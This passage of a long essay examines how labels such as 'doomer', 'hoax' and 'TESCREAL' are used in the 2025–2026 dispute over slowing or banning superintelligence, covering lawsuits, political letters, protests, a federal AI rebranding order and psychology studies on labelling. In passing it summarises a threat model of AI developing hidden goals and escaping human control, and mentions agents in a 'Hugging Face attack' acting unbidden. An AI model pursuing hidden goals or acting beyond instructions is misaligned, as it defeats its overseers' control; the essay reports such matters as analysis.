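On 18 September, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed in public to slow down, and that this would deprive customers of better products. Of all these cases, this one follows most directly from asking for restraint, because the subscribers would have had no grounds to sue without that call.

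The risk of an antitrust suit has little to do with stigma. If the heads of four car companies announced within days of one another that they favoured slower progress on engines, a customer's lawyer would probably file a complaint. Antitrust law allows damages of three times the loss, which attracts such suits.

The plaintiffs face two obstacles. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that point to an agreement, not just that competitors behaved alike. Altman's endorsement of Amodei's essay within hours helps them, though people can agree with an essay without making a deal. Second, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine lets competitors jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Asking Congress to impose pacing is therefore much safer for competitors than agreeing to it among themselves.

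Even a weak suit can make people careful. A company lawyer who reads the complaint will advise executives to say less about pacing, and to address what they do say to legislators. Amodei's second essay, in November, was mostly about legislation. That is consistent with legal caution, but he had also had two months to see that voluntary coordination was making no progress.

### Moreno's letter and the complaints in Washington

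Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October accusing him of an "alarmist approach". He asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to put their savings into the company while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports the evidence Moreno cited, which included Jacob Coxon's resignation post and an estimate by Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Amodei himself had given a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Moreno concluded that Amodei's instinct was to "wreak havoc on the public SI discourse" ("SI" is the government's new name for AI).

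His question about investors is a good one, because anyone who bought shares in a company with a one in four chance of contributing to a disaster would want to know what the company planned to do about it. But it's a strange reason to ask for silence, since American securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose its serious risks. If Amodei believes his own figure, keeping quiet about it before the sale would be worse than repeating it.

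Moreno wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI could improve lives, strengthen national security and defend against the threats he described. The senator's letter carried no legal penalty, and Amodei ignored the advice. Eight weeks later, he published another long essay on the dangers.

Others shared Moreno's irritation. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi 2026), an Axios article of 24 October, reported that legislators, their staff and other insiders in both parties wished AI founders would stop talking and build their products safely. They complained that executives switch between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in a single appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans".

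The Democrats she quotes had other grievances. Representative Ro Khanna objected that Altman wanted the public to accept some bad outcomes for the sake of the benefits, and said nobody should trust billionaires to keep people safe. Senator Chris Murphy wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money and its closeness to Trump. Both complaints are about too little restraint. The executives have lost standing in Washington, but partly because they run AI companies. An advocate of a ban could agree with everything Khanna and Murphy said.

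A few critics did attack the person along with the belief. *Hey Dario* (2026), a 14 September editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, called Amodei "the effective altruist", as if that were his occupation, and told him and his colleagues to "shut up and code". It also repeated a comparison with Oppenheimer, whom Truman called a "crybaby scientist" after Oppenheimer spoke of having blood on his hands. This is plainly an attempt to stigmatize, using the best-known precedent. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance eight years after he met Truman, so it would be rash to conclude that nothing more will happen to Amodei.

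### Violence blamed on "doomer" rhetoric

Early on 10 April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors said he was carrying a document about the threat of human extinction from AI. Some accelerationists quickly blamed the doomers, arguing that people who keep saying AI will kill everyone should expect someone to act on it.

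PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide halt to frontier training, condemned the attack. It confirmed that the suspect had posted in its public chat forum, but said he had no role in the organization. The previous November, OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors because of a threat from a founder of another group, Stop AI. Stop AI said it had already expelled him for assaulting a member, and had warned the police and OpenAI.

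The accusation has some basis. A person who believes that a few named executives are about to kill his family may think violence is justified, and the more people hear that message, the more likely it is to reach someone unstable. Yudkowsky gave critics something to quote when he wrote in a 2023 essay for Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He meant that states should enforce a treaty, as they enforce other treaties, but a careless reader could think he was endorsing attacks by individuals, which he has argued are wrong and would not stop AI.

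More than 130,000 people have signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. An attack also doesn't show that the attacker's fear was false. Someone who firebombs a factory might be right that it is poisoning the river. If strong moral language is to blame for what strangers do after hearing it, Andreessen's statement that slowing AI is a form of murder deserves the same suspicion. Altman's response was milder than that of many people who claimed to defend him. He asked for calmer rhetoric, and in the same post he called public fear and anxiety about AI justified.

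The charge harms campaigners even if it is unfair. A group that organizes peaceful protests now has to answer for anyone who ever joined its forum, while a company lobbying for looser rules faces no similar demand.

### Dropped words and renamed institutes

Governments have retreated from the word "safety". The first international AI meeting, in Britain in 2023, was the AI Safety Summit. The Paris meeting of February 2025 was the AI Action Summit, and New Delhi held the AI Impact Summit a year later. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

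Lutnick's remark suggests that he objected mainly to rules about bias and speech. For years the word "safety" has covered both those rules and the fear of extinction. The British government also said its institute would no longer deal with bias or free speech, and would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks. The institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept much of its work, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the subject that worries doomers most.

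In the United States the pressure reached individual scientists. Wired reported in March 2025 that the government had sent a new partnership agreement to outside researchers who worked with the American institute. The new version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". A university researcher who wanted to keep the partnership had a reason to describe the same work in other words. This is closer to the concealment Goffman described than anything that has happened to a chief executive, and these researchers had much less power to refuse.

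People have also been backing away from "effective altruism". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the terminology and thought it a bit outdated, though her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy. She seemed to be distancing herself, but the movement had lost much of its reputation in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, turned out to have taken customers' money. The public argument about extinction began six months later, so the embarrassment may have more to do with Bankman-Fried than with anyone who says "decel". Open Philanthropy said it changed its name to Coefficient Giving because it planned to work with more donors.

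Dropping a name is weak evidence unless people drop the position too, and many advocates have become blunter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided to put public warnings ahead of technical research, and its leaders then titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lab employees have become more open too. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn about AI. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, but in September 2026 Hubinger backed Coxon under his own name.

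Counting the people who speak publicly doesn't show how many stay silent, because those who hide their worries from an employer don't appear in news reports. But public letters had many more names in 2026 than in 2024, and one would expect fewer if fear of the label had been growing.

### The White House accord and Anthropic's growth

Dario Amodei attended a White House gathering two weeks after Trump accused him of posing as an angel. The leading labs signed a voluntary accord on industry standards there on 29 September, Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls the accord self-regulatory. Trump described it as morally binding, which means a company could break it without legal consequences.

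People who are truly stigmatized don't usually get such invitations. But the people who had warned about AI did not set the terms. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, citing press reports, wrote in early October that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played a central part in forming the accord and that Jensen Huang had helped recruit other companies. They told the administration that it was serving the chief executives of big technology companies.

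Their letter also contains awkward evidence of Anthropic's influence. 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* reports that the May plan to review frontier models, which Trump later weakened, was at first compulsory. It included a 60-day government evaluation, 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, and a power to block models the government found too dangerous. The senators say the administration made the plan voluntary and narrowed it after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. If the reports are right, Anthropic helped soften a White House plan to restrain AI about two months after the Pentagon had declared the company a security risk.

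Investors weren't put off either. Moreno wrote that they were discussing valuing Anthropic at nearly $2 trillion, or about 42 times its revenue. That implies revenue of some $48 billion, so the $200 million Pentagon contract is worth less than half of one percent of it. The wider ban could cost far more, since many large companies do some military work. Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* that Anthropic's shares soared on 30 November, the day Amodei asked Congress for power over his own company's training runs. The rise may have had nothing to do with the essay. Someone who believes the capture charge would say investors liked the idea of regulation. Either way, asking for limits didn't make the company poorer that day. Politicians were less receptive, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote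 in National Review that his proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### People without a company behind them

The companies' good fortune is a poor guide to how much the labels have harmed everyone else. Amodei can afford to sue the Pentagon in two courts, and when David Sacks attacked Jack Clark by name in October 2025, Clark had a large company's communications staff to help him answer. A junior researcher, a congressional aide or the founder of a three-person nonprofit has no such protection.

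The clearest harm to lab employees has come from their employers, and it predates most of the insults from Washington. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company, which Daniel Kokotajlo refused to do. Altman then apologized and dropped the condition. That April, OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, accusing him of leaking information. He said the document was harmless, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about its poor security. OpenAI denied firing him for raising such concerns. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to reach superintelligence before China, so he would not have been called a decel, and if OpenAI punished him for speaking up, it did so because he had embarrassed the company.

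Several people who left their jobs or lost fights over safety have done well since. Ilya Sutskever, who voted to fire Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in 2025. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and Anthropic hired him within weeks. Helen Toner lost her seat on OpenAI's board, as directors usually do after a failed attempt to remove a chief executive, and later became interim head of the Georgetown think tank where she worked. Coxon's resignation united three senators from different sides of the AI debate behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

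These people are unusually employable, though. Sutskever could have raised money whatever he believed, and a rival lab was always likely to want Leike. Someone who works on AI policy for a nonprofit depends on a handful of donors and on officials who are willing to meet. If a Republican legislator's office stops answering emails because the president has called the subject a hoax, the nonprofit loses the access it exists to gain, and no lawsuit or news story records the loss.

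## Attempts to stigmatize the pursuit of superintelligence

Since 2025, many campaigners for restraint have tried to make building superintelligence disreputable, no matter who does it or how carefully. They can try to shame developers, though they cannot subpoena anyone or cancel a contract.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban, on 22 October 2025. The preamble distinguishes "innovative AI tools", which it says may bring health and prosperity, from systems that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would cover only the second kind. According to the preamble, the statement aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

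In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Legislators who privately favour a ban may keep quiet because they think their colleagues would find the idea cranky. A public list of names might change that where a private briefing won't, because each legislator knows the others have seen it too. Such a list counters the kind of concealment Goffman described.

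The organizers chose many signatories who don't usually sign letters about AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* listed five Nobel laureates, along with religious leaders and major public figures from the left and the right, and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon. A list that includes both Bannon and the Duchess of Sussex is hard to dismiss as the work of one faction. However, none of the three company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction signed this one.

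More than 15,000 people signed on the first day, and the total soon passed 50,000. It now stands at 134,015, including some who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. Signing online takes little effort, though, and the signers are self-selected.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, complained that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. He had a point, since nobody has said how to tell when the conditions for lifting the ban are met. Vagueness matters less if the aim is a taboo, since people can agree that something is wrong before lawyers define it. But it also lets any company claim that its next model isn't superintelligence.

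### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had published their book five weeks earlier. Their argument starts with how companies make AI. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model gives good answers, rather than writing the model line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the model has.

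Training rewards behaviour, they argue, so the aims that develop may only resemble the ones the engineers wanted. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, and people now enjoy calorie-free artificial sweeteners. A superintelligence with similarly skewed aims would take whatever resources it needed, and people couldn't stop it. The first failure would kill everyone, so nobody could try again.

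Critics reply that developers, unlike evolution, can choose their training data and test the results. The philosopher William MacAskill also objected that the book's argument relies on a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those lessons may not carry over to the first AI able to defeat humanity, because no earlier system will have had that ability. The Hugging Face attack is consistent with both views, because the agents did something nobody had asked for, and people survived and could study what happened.

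The authors want a treaty that would bar anyone from keeping more than a handful of top AI chips without international monitoring. They suggest a limit of eight of the best chips from 2024. They would also outlaw research into more powerful AI methods. Together these rules would shut down most of what the frontier companies do.

The "anyone" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes careful developers. Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should be at the front. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no lab's precautions are good enough yet, and the most conscientious lab is doing the same wrong as the most careless. A taboo has to cover careful labs too, since a prohibition that exempts responsible people will soon exempt everyone who claims to be responsible.

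The book became a bestseller in the United States. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, praised it on the jacket, evidently undeterred by the "doomer" label. Shanahan did so even though he said he doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction.

### Protests, hunger strikes and calls to resign

In June 2025, about 60 members of PauseAI held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London offices. They accused Google of breaking a promise it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how it tests its models. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without the usual safety report and published one only weeks later. The complaint was about one act and could be checked, and Google could have avoided it by publishing the report on time.

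The hunger strikers that September asked for much more. Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on its managers and staff to end the race. A few days later, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside DeepMind. They wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop building frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Trazzi stopped on medical advice after a week, and Sheremet lasted a little over two.

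The hunger strikers' demand is clever because a conditional promise requires nothing of a company unless its rivals agree, and every lab says it is racing only because the others are. In January 2026, an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. Nobody can show that the hunger strike influenced his answer.

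Members of Stop AI went further and blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested several of them. At trial, they wanted to use a necessity defence, arguing that they had broken a minor law to prevent a much greater harm. They would have had to persuade a jury that the harm was imminent and that they had no lawful way to prevent it. The second point would have been difficult to prove because they could have tried lawful options such as writing to Congress.

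Some campaigners ask AI lab employees to resign. A well-known precedent is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after he learned that Germany was not close to having a bomb. His colleagues finished the bomb without him, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

The case for resigning is that skilled researchers are scarce and respected ones improve a company's reputation. One objection is that the company will hire someone less worried. Another is that the researcher may go to work for another AI developer, as Jan Leike did when he went straight from OpenAI to Anthropic. Coxon's resignation probably had more effect through the attention it drew than through the loss of his work.

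People who worry about AI have also disagreed about whether to help the labs recruit. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong member, urged the careers organization 80,000 Hours to drop OpenAI from its job board. 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI jobs that it thought would help with safety or security. Working for a company that is trying to build superintelligence thus remained an acceptable career even among people who think superintelligence could kill everyone.

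### Reproaches against builders and accelerationists

Coxon's charge that the labs are "gambling with our lives" is harder to dismiss than most insults, because several lab heads have published their own estimates of the odds. Amodei puts the chance of things going very badly at one in four, so he can't call it a smear to say that he is taking a serious risk with other people's lives. He can only argue that the risk would be greater without him.

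Whether he is right depends on how much Anthropic's safety research lowers the chance of extinction and how much its competition raises it by speeding up the race. Nobody has measured either. If the research lowers the chance by two percentage points and the competition raises it by three, the world would be safer without the company by one point, or 82 million expected lives. If the two numbers were reversed, Anthropic would save 82 million expected lives. An outsider can reasonably suspect that people who own shares in the company will estimate these numbers in its favor.

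In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Émile P. Torres extends the criticism of the labs to the people who warn about them, arguing that doomers have done more than accelerationists to speed up the race. Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had co-founded. Hassabis approached another co-founder there, the investor Peter Thiel, who put $1.85 million into DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind the following year and later led Anthropic's first large funding round. Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and announced his own AI company four months later. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, and joked that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it.

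Most of this history is accurate, and it is embarrassing. But Torres goes too far in suggesting that there would probably be no race without the doomers. Modern AI grew out of work on neural networks by Hinton and others who had little to do with Yudkowsky, and Google researchers invented the design behind today's chatbots in 2017 for translation. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, the race would probably have started later. The history also reflects differently on Musk, who has to explain why he joined a race that he wanted paused, than on Yudkowsky, who has spent two decades arguing against what he first promoted.

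Accelerationists get harsher names, such as "pro-extinctionist" and "successionist", for someone who would welcome AI replacing humanity. These names fit a few people who have said they would. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. The founders of e/acc wrote that they felt no special loyalty to biological life. But the names are unfair to an investor who just wants AI to make drugs cheaper. Critics who apply them that broadly are making the same mistake as Andreessen, who attributed a wish for death to people who want AI slowed.

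### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and set out their argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are mostly hopes of transforming humanity through technology and spreading it through space. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.

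Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share founders, members and donors, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They say doomers and accelerationists disagree only about how to reach the same utopia, and that both camps use an imagined future to justify vast projects and distract attention from the harm AI does now, especially to minorities. Gebru and Torres also object to AGI as an engineering goal, because a system meant to do everything has no defined scope, so nobody can test whether it is safe for its purpose. This objection is a good one, and it doesn't depend on their claims about how the movements are connected or about eugenics.

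People from several camps have criticized the label. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, said it treats very different philosophies as one movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who write from the left, called the idea a conspiracy theory. The philosopher Seth Lazar found it highly polemical and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that "polemical" is in the eye of the beholder.

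The charge of shared roots has some basis, since the same few people were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the groups that want them stopped. But an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true, and most people who worry about AI never adopted the other beliefs that "TESCREAL" groups together. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets. A Catholic bishop who signs a call to ban superintelligence is not a transhumanist, and neither is Bannon, who attacks transhumanism. "TESCREAL" is informative as a description of a social circle in California around 2010, but as a label for anyone who mentions extinction it is less accurate than "doomer", which at least refers to something the person believes.

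### The labels against the four tests

The people who use labels to stigmatize the pursuit of superintelligence have little power over their targets. "TESCREAL" comes mainly from academics and journalists, whereas the people who use "doomer" include White House advisers and the head of one of the world's most valuable companies. Bernie Sanders is the most senior American politician to call for a ban on superintelligence, and he has not been able to pass one.

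Outsiders have not taken up the labels much either. "TESCREAL" takes a paragraph to explain, so it does not work in a headline. The plainer charge of recklessness has spread further, with help from the labs' own employees.

Investors have not shunned the labs. Regulators are investigating them over particular incidents and possible harm to consumers, but no agency has acted against a company for pursuing superintelligence.

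Companies pursuing superintelligence are open about that goal. Ilya Sutskever put it in the name of his company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024, and Mark Zuckerberg named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman qualified the goal in November 2025, promising to build a "humanist superintelligence" that would stay under human control.

The builders bear much less of a stigma than the people they are sometimes paired with. "Reckless" is on the whole a fairer word than "doomer" because it describes conduct. A company can rebut it by changing what it does or by showing that the conduct is safe, while someone called a doomer can only change his mind.

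### Doubts inside the industry

AI companies' own employees may matter more than campaigners, because the companies can't dismiss them as ignorant or jealous. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research (using AI to build better AI).

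The signatories asked for a means of slowing AI development but had not yet asked anyone to use it. Someone could sign such a letter and keep building frontier models with a clear conscience, so it is poor evidence that the signatories think the work shameful. It is better evidence about fear of speaking out. Over a thousand people listed their jobs when they signed, while in 2024 some of their colleagues would voice the same worry only anonymously. Having so many signatories also protects each of them.

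In late November Madison Mills of Axios reported, according to VandeHei and Allen's summary, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. "Many" and "some" could mean hundreds of people or a few dozen, and unhappy employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Amodei confirmed part of the story when he disclosed Anthropic's delays.

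On 30 November, two company leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a memo proposing limits on superintelligence. The limits are relative to human ability, so they would rise if people became more capable, perhaps with AI's help. The memo's important concession was that perfect alignment might not be enough. For years the labs had answered the fear of extinction by saying they would solve alignment first. If people could still lose control of a system that shares their aims, that answer is incomplete, and there is a case for limiting capability itself.

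Altman and Brockman, however, accept the goal of building superintelligence. Their plan would let companies build it in stages, with permission. The stigma would apply to anyone who skipped a stage. The nuclear taboo similarly allows possession of nuclear weapons but forbids a particular use of them.

Other executives have said similar things. Suleyman told Axios that there was "no path forward without regulation". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, which uses the word "superintelligence" in the name of its AI lab, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Such statements give campaigners criticism they can use against the project, but they also make the executives look responsible, which may protect it.

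### The order of 29 September 2026

The US government adopted "super intelligence" as a favorable term for AI while the labs were growing more nervous about superintelligence. Trump had used the term at the United Nations the week before, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on Truth Social. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

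Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance presented the order together with the labs' voluntary accord and praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

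*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the order doesn't change which technologies federal law covers, and that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. For now, "SI" has the same statutory definition as AI, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The lawyers expect some trouble in the meantime, because state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules still refer to AI.

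On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". He named no penalty, and *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the order binds only federal agencies. Axios found "artificial intelligence" on some of the White House's own pages. *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Trump scolded The Wall Street Journal later that month for using the term, and relays a worry that the word is becoming a test of political loyalty.

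If so, "enemy" marks disloyalty to Trump and has little to do with opinions about AI. It would apply to an accelerationist who says "AI" out of habit but not to a campaigner who calls for a ban on "SI". The label therefore does not particularly harm advocates of restraint, though it shows how casually the president uses such words.

Agencies have complied unevenly with the order. *State Department orders staff to call AI 'super intelligence'* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department extended the term to emails, speeches and job titles. But the department's web page for Pax Silica, a scheme to secure the AI supply chain, describes a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Pentagon used the old term when it announced a project a day after the order. The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word, which is how the industry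 spells the technology people fear.

On 13 November, after a telecommunications failure had grounded every flight in the country, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be to blame. "We call it 'SI' around here," Mullin replied. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, thought Mullin was almost joking, but many people online found the reply absurd.

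Some politicians have refused. The day after the order, Governor Newsom told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier model close to the "high bar" of real superintelligence.

### Prestige or an empty word

The order could help the builders by making their goal sound like a national achievement. The White House now runs a children's competition in "super intelligence" and has a Super Intelligence Task Force. Musk said he would rename his AI unit SpaceXSI, and Jeff Bezos told Fox News that he liked the new term because "artificial" was unflattering. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) treats the change as an effort to rescue an unpopular product. An official in this administration would find it hard to call the pursuit of superintelligence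 shameful when federal press releases celebrate having it.

But AI companies were proud of the word "superintelligence" before Trump adopted it, so he could add little prestige, and he has done more to blur its meaning. The demand to ban superintelligence depends on distinguishing it from ordinary AI, and the federal definition removes that distinction. Under that definition, the Future of Life Institute's statement would prohibit spam filters, so an opponent can now make the demand sound ridiculous without arguing against it. In the 1950s, Dulles tried to erase the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Trump has blurred the distinction between kinds of AI just as effectively by calling ordinary AI "superintelligence", though nothing suggests that this was his reason.

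The confusion might also backfire on the industry. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for its detention centres, and the phrase may alarm people who have heard that superintelligence could kill everyone.

Lieu, Altman, Brockman and Wang still rely on the older meaning. Trump himself slipped back into it on Friday 4 December. Giella reports that he called the new term more accurate than the old one, but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. That caution makes sense for highly capable systems, but not for all AI, which includes spam filters. Campaigners who want a ban can avoid the confusion by defining their target by what a system can do, as any bill would have to. Kratsios's definition could make that easier if it sets a high bar like Lieu's, or harder if Congress writes "Super Intelligence"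 into law as another name for all AI.

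## Whether the labels move public opinion and votes

Reporters have adopted "doomer", but politicians who oppose restraint also need voters to use it, or at least to trust people worried about AI less after hearing it. Psychologists have tested this kind of effect on an older label, "conspiracy theory", which people also use to dismiss a claim without arguing against it. The most similar label in the AI dispute is "hoax".

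### Whether a label lowers belief

In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), the psychologist Michael Wood found that calling claims "conspiracy theories" didn't make them less believable, though he had expected it to. In his first experiment, 150 Americans recruited online rated how likely 20 claims were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifteen were general suspicions, for example that the government allows terrorism on its own soil. The other five described things the authorities had done, such as mind-control experiments on citizens. Some participants saw the claims called "conspiracy theories", and the rest saw them called "ideas". The general suspicions scored an average of 2.46 in both groups. The true claims scored 3.34 with the "conspiracy theories" label and 3.23 without it, a gap small enough to be chance.

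People may have already made up their minds about such claims, so Wood invented a scandal about Canadian election funding and showed 802 Americans a news article about it. The headline mentioned either "conspiracy theories" or "corruption allegations". Readers who saw "conspiracy theories" found the accusations slightly less credible on a scale from 1 to 7 (4.81 against 4.89). The difference was 0.07 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, and was not statistically significant. The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small.

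Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated the first experiment with 170 Americans and again found almost no effect. The label didn't make people agree less with the claims or expect believers to face more ridicule. Forty-two participants who had read about "ideas" later remembered reading about "conspiracy theories", so they seem to have supplied the label themselves.

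In three further studies, with 150 to 199 people each, Douglas and colleagues tested the reverse effect, whether disbelief makes people more likely to use the label. The less people believed a statement, the more they wanted to call it a conspiracy theory, and they preferred that label for statements the researchers had made less believable. If "doomer" works the same way, its spread mostly reflects how many people already disagreed with the warnings and is a poor guide to how many changed their minds on hearing the word.

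The tone of a statement may matter more than the label it uses. In a later experiment, 1,000 American adults responded to statements about the theory that Lee Harvey Oswald had help in killing President Kennedy. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief averaged 6.25 when the statement was neutral but 4.78 when it dismissed the theory as unjustified and "just another conspiracy theory". That is a large drop, but the wording probably exaggerated it, because believers had to disagree with the dismissive statement to express their view, and people tend to agree with the statements they are given in surveys.

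Trump's use of "hoax" is closer to that dismissive sentence than to Wood's headline. It also came from a president many of his listeners trust, whereas Wood's participants read an unfamiliar news site about another country's politics. The null results therefore give reason to doubt that the word "doomer" alone changes many minds, but less reason to doubt that Trump can change them.

All these experiments measured what people told a researcher in private. A label could leave those answers unchanged and still make people reluctant to speak up. Douglas and colleagues describe earlier research in which French internet users wrote a text either defending or attacking conspiracy theories about the 2015 shooting at the magazine Charlie Hebdo. Those who wrote a defence were more afraid of social exclusion. Both groups saw the words "conspiracy theories", so the experiment can't separate the effect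 of the label from that of the claim. It does suggest how fewer people could voice an opinion at work even if polls showed no change in how many hold it.

### Activists and their message

"Doomer" describes a person, so research on how people see activists may be more relevant than research on claims. The psychologist Nadia Bashir and her colleagues published several such studies in 2013. In one, 228 Americans described typical feminists and environmentalists. Pacific Standard's *Environmentalism?* reports that "tree-hugger" and "hippie" were among the most common words for environmentalists.

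In the main experiment on environmentalists, 140 Americans read an article urging people to live more sustainably. A third of them learned that the writer held rallies outside chemical research laboratories. Another third learned that he organized social events to raise money for environmental groups, and the rest read nothing about activism. Those who read about the rallies were less motivated to recycle or take similar steps than either of the other groups. Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, adds that readers resisted partly because they didn't want to associate with someone like him.

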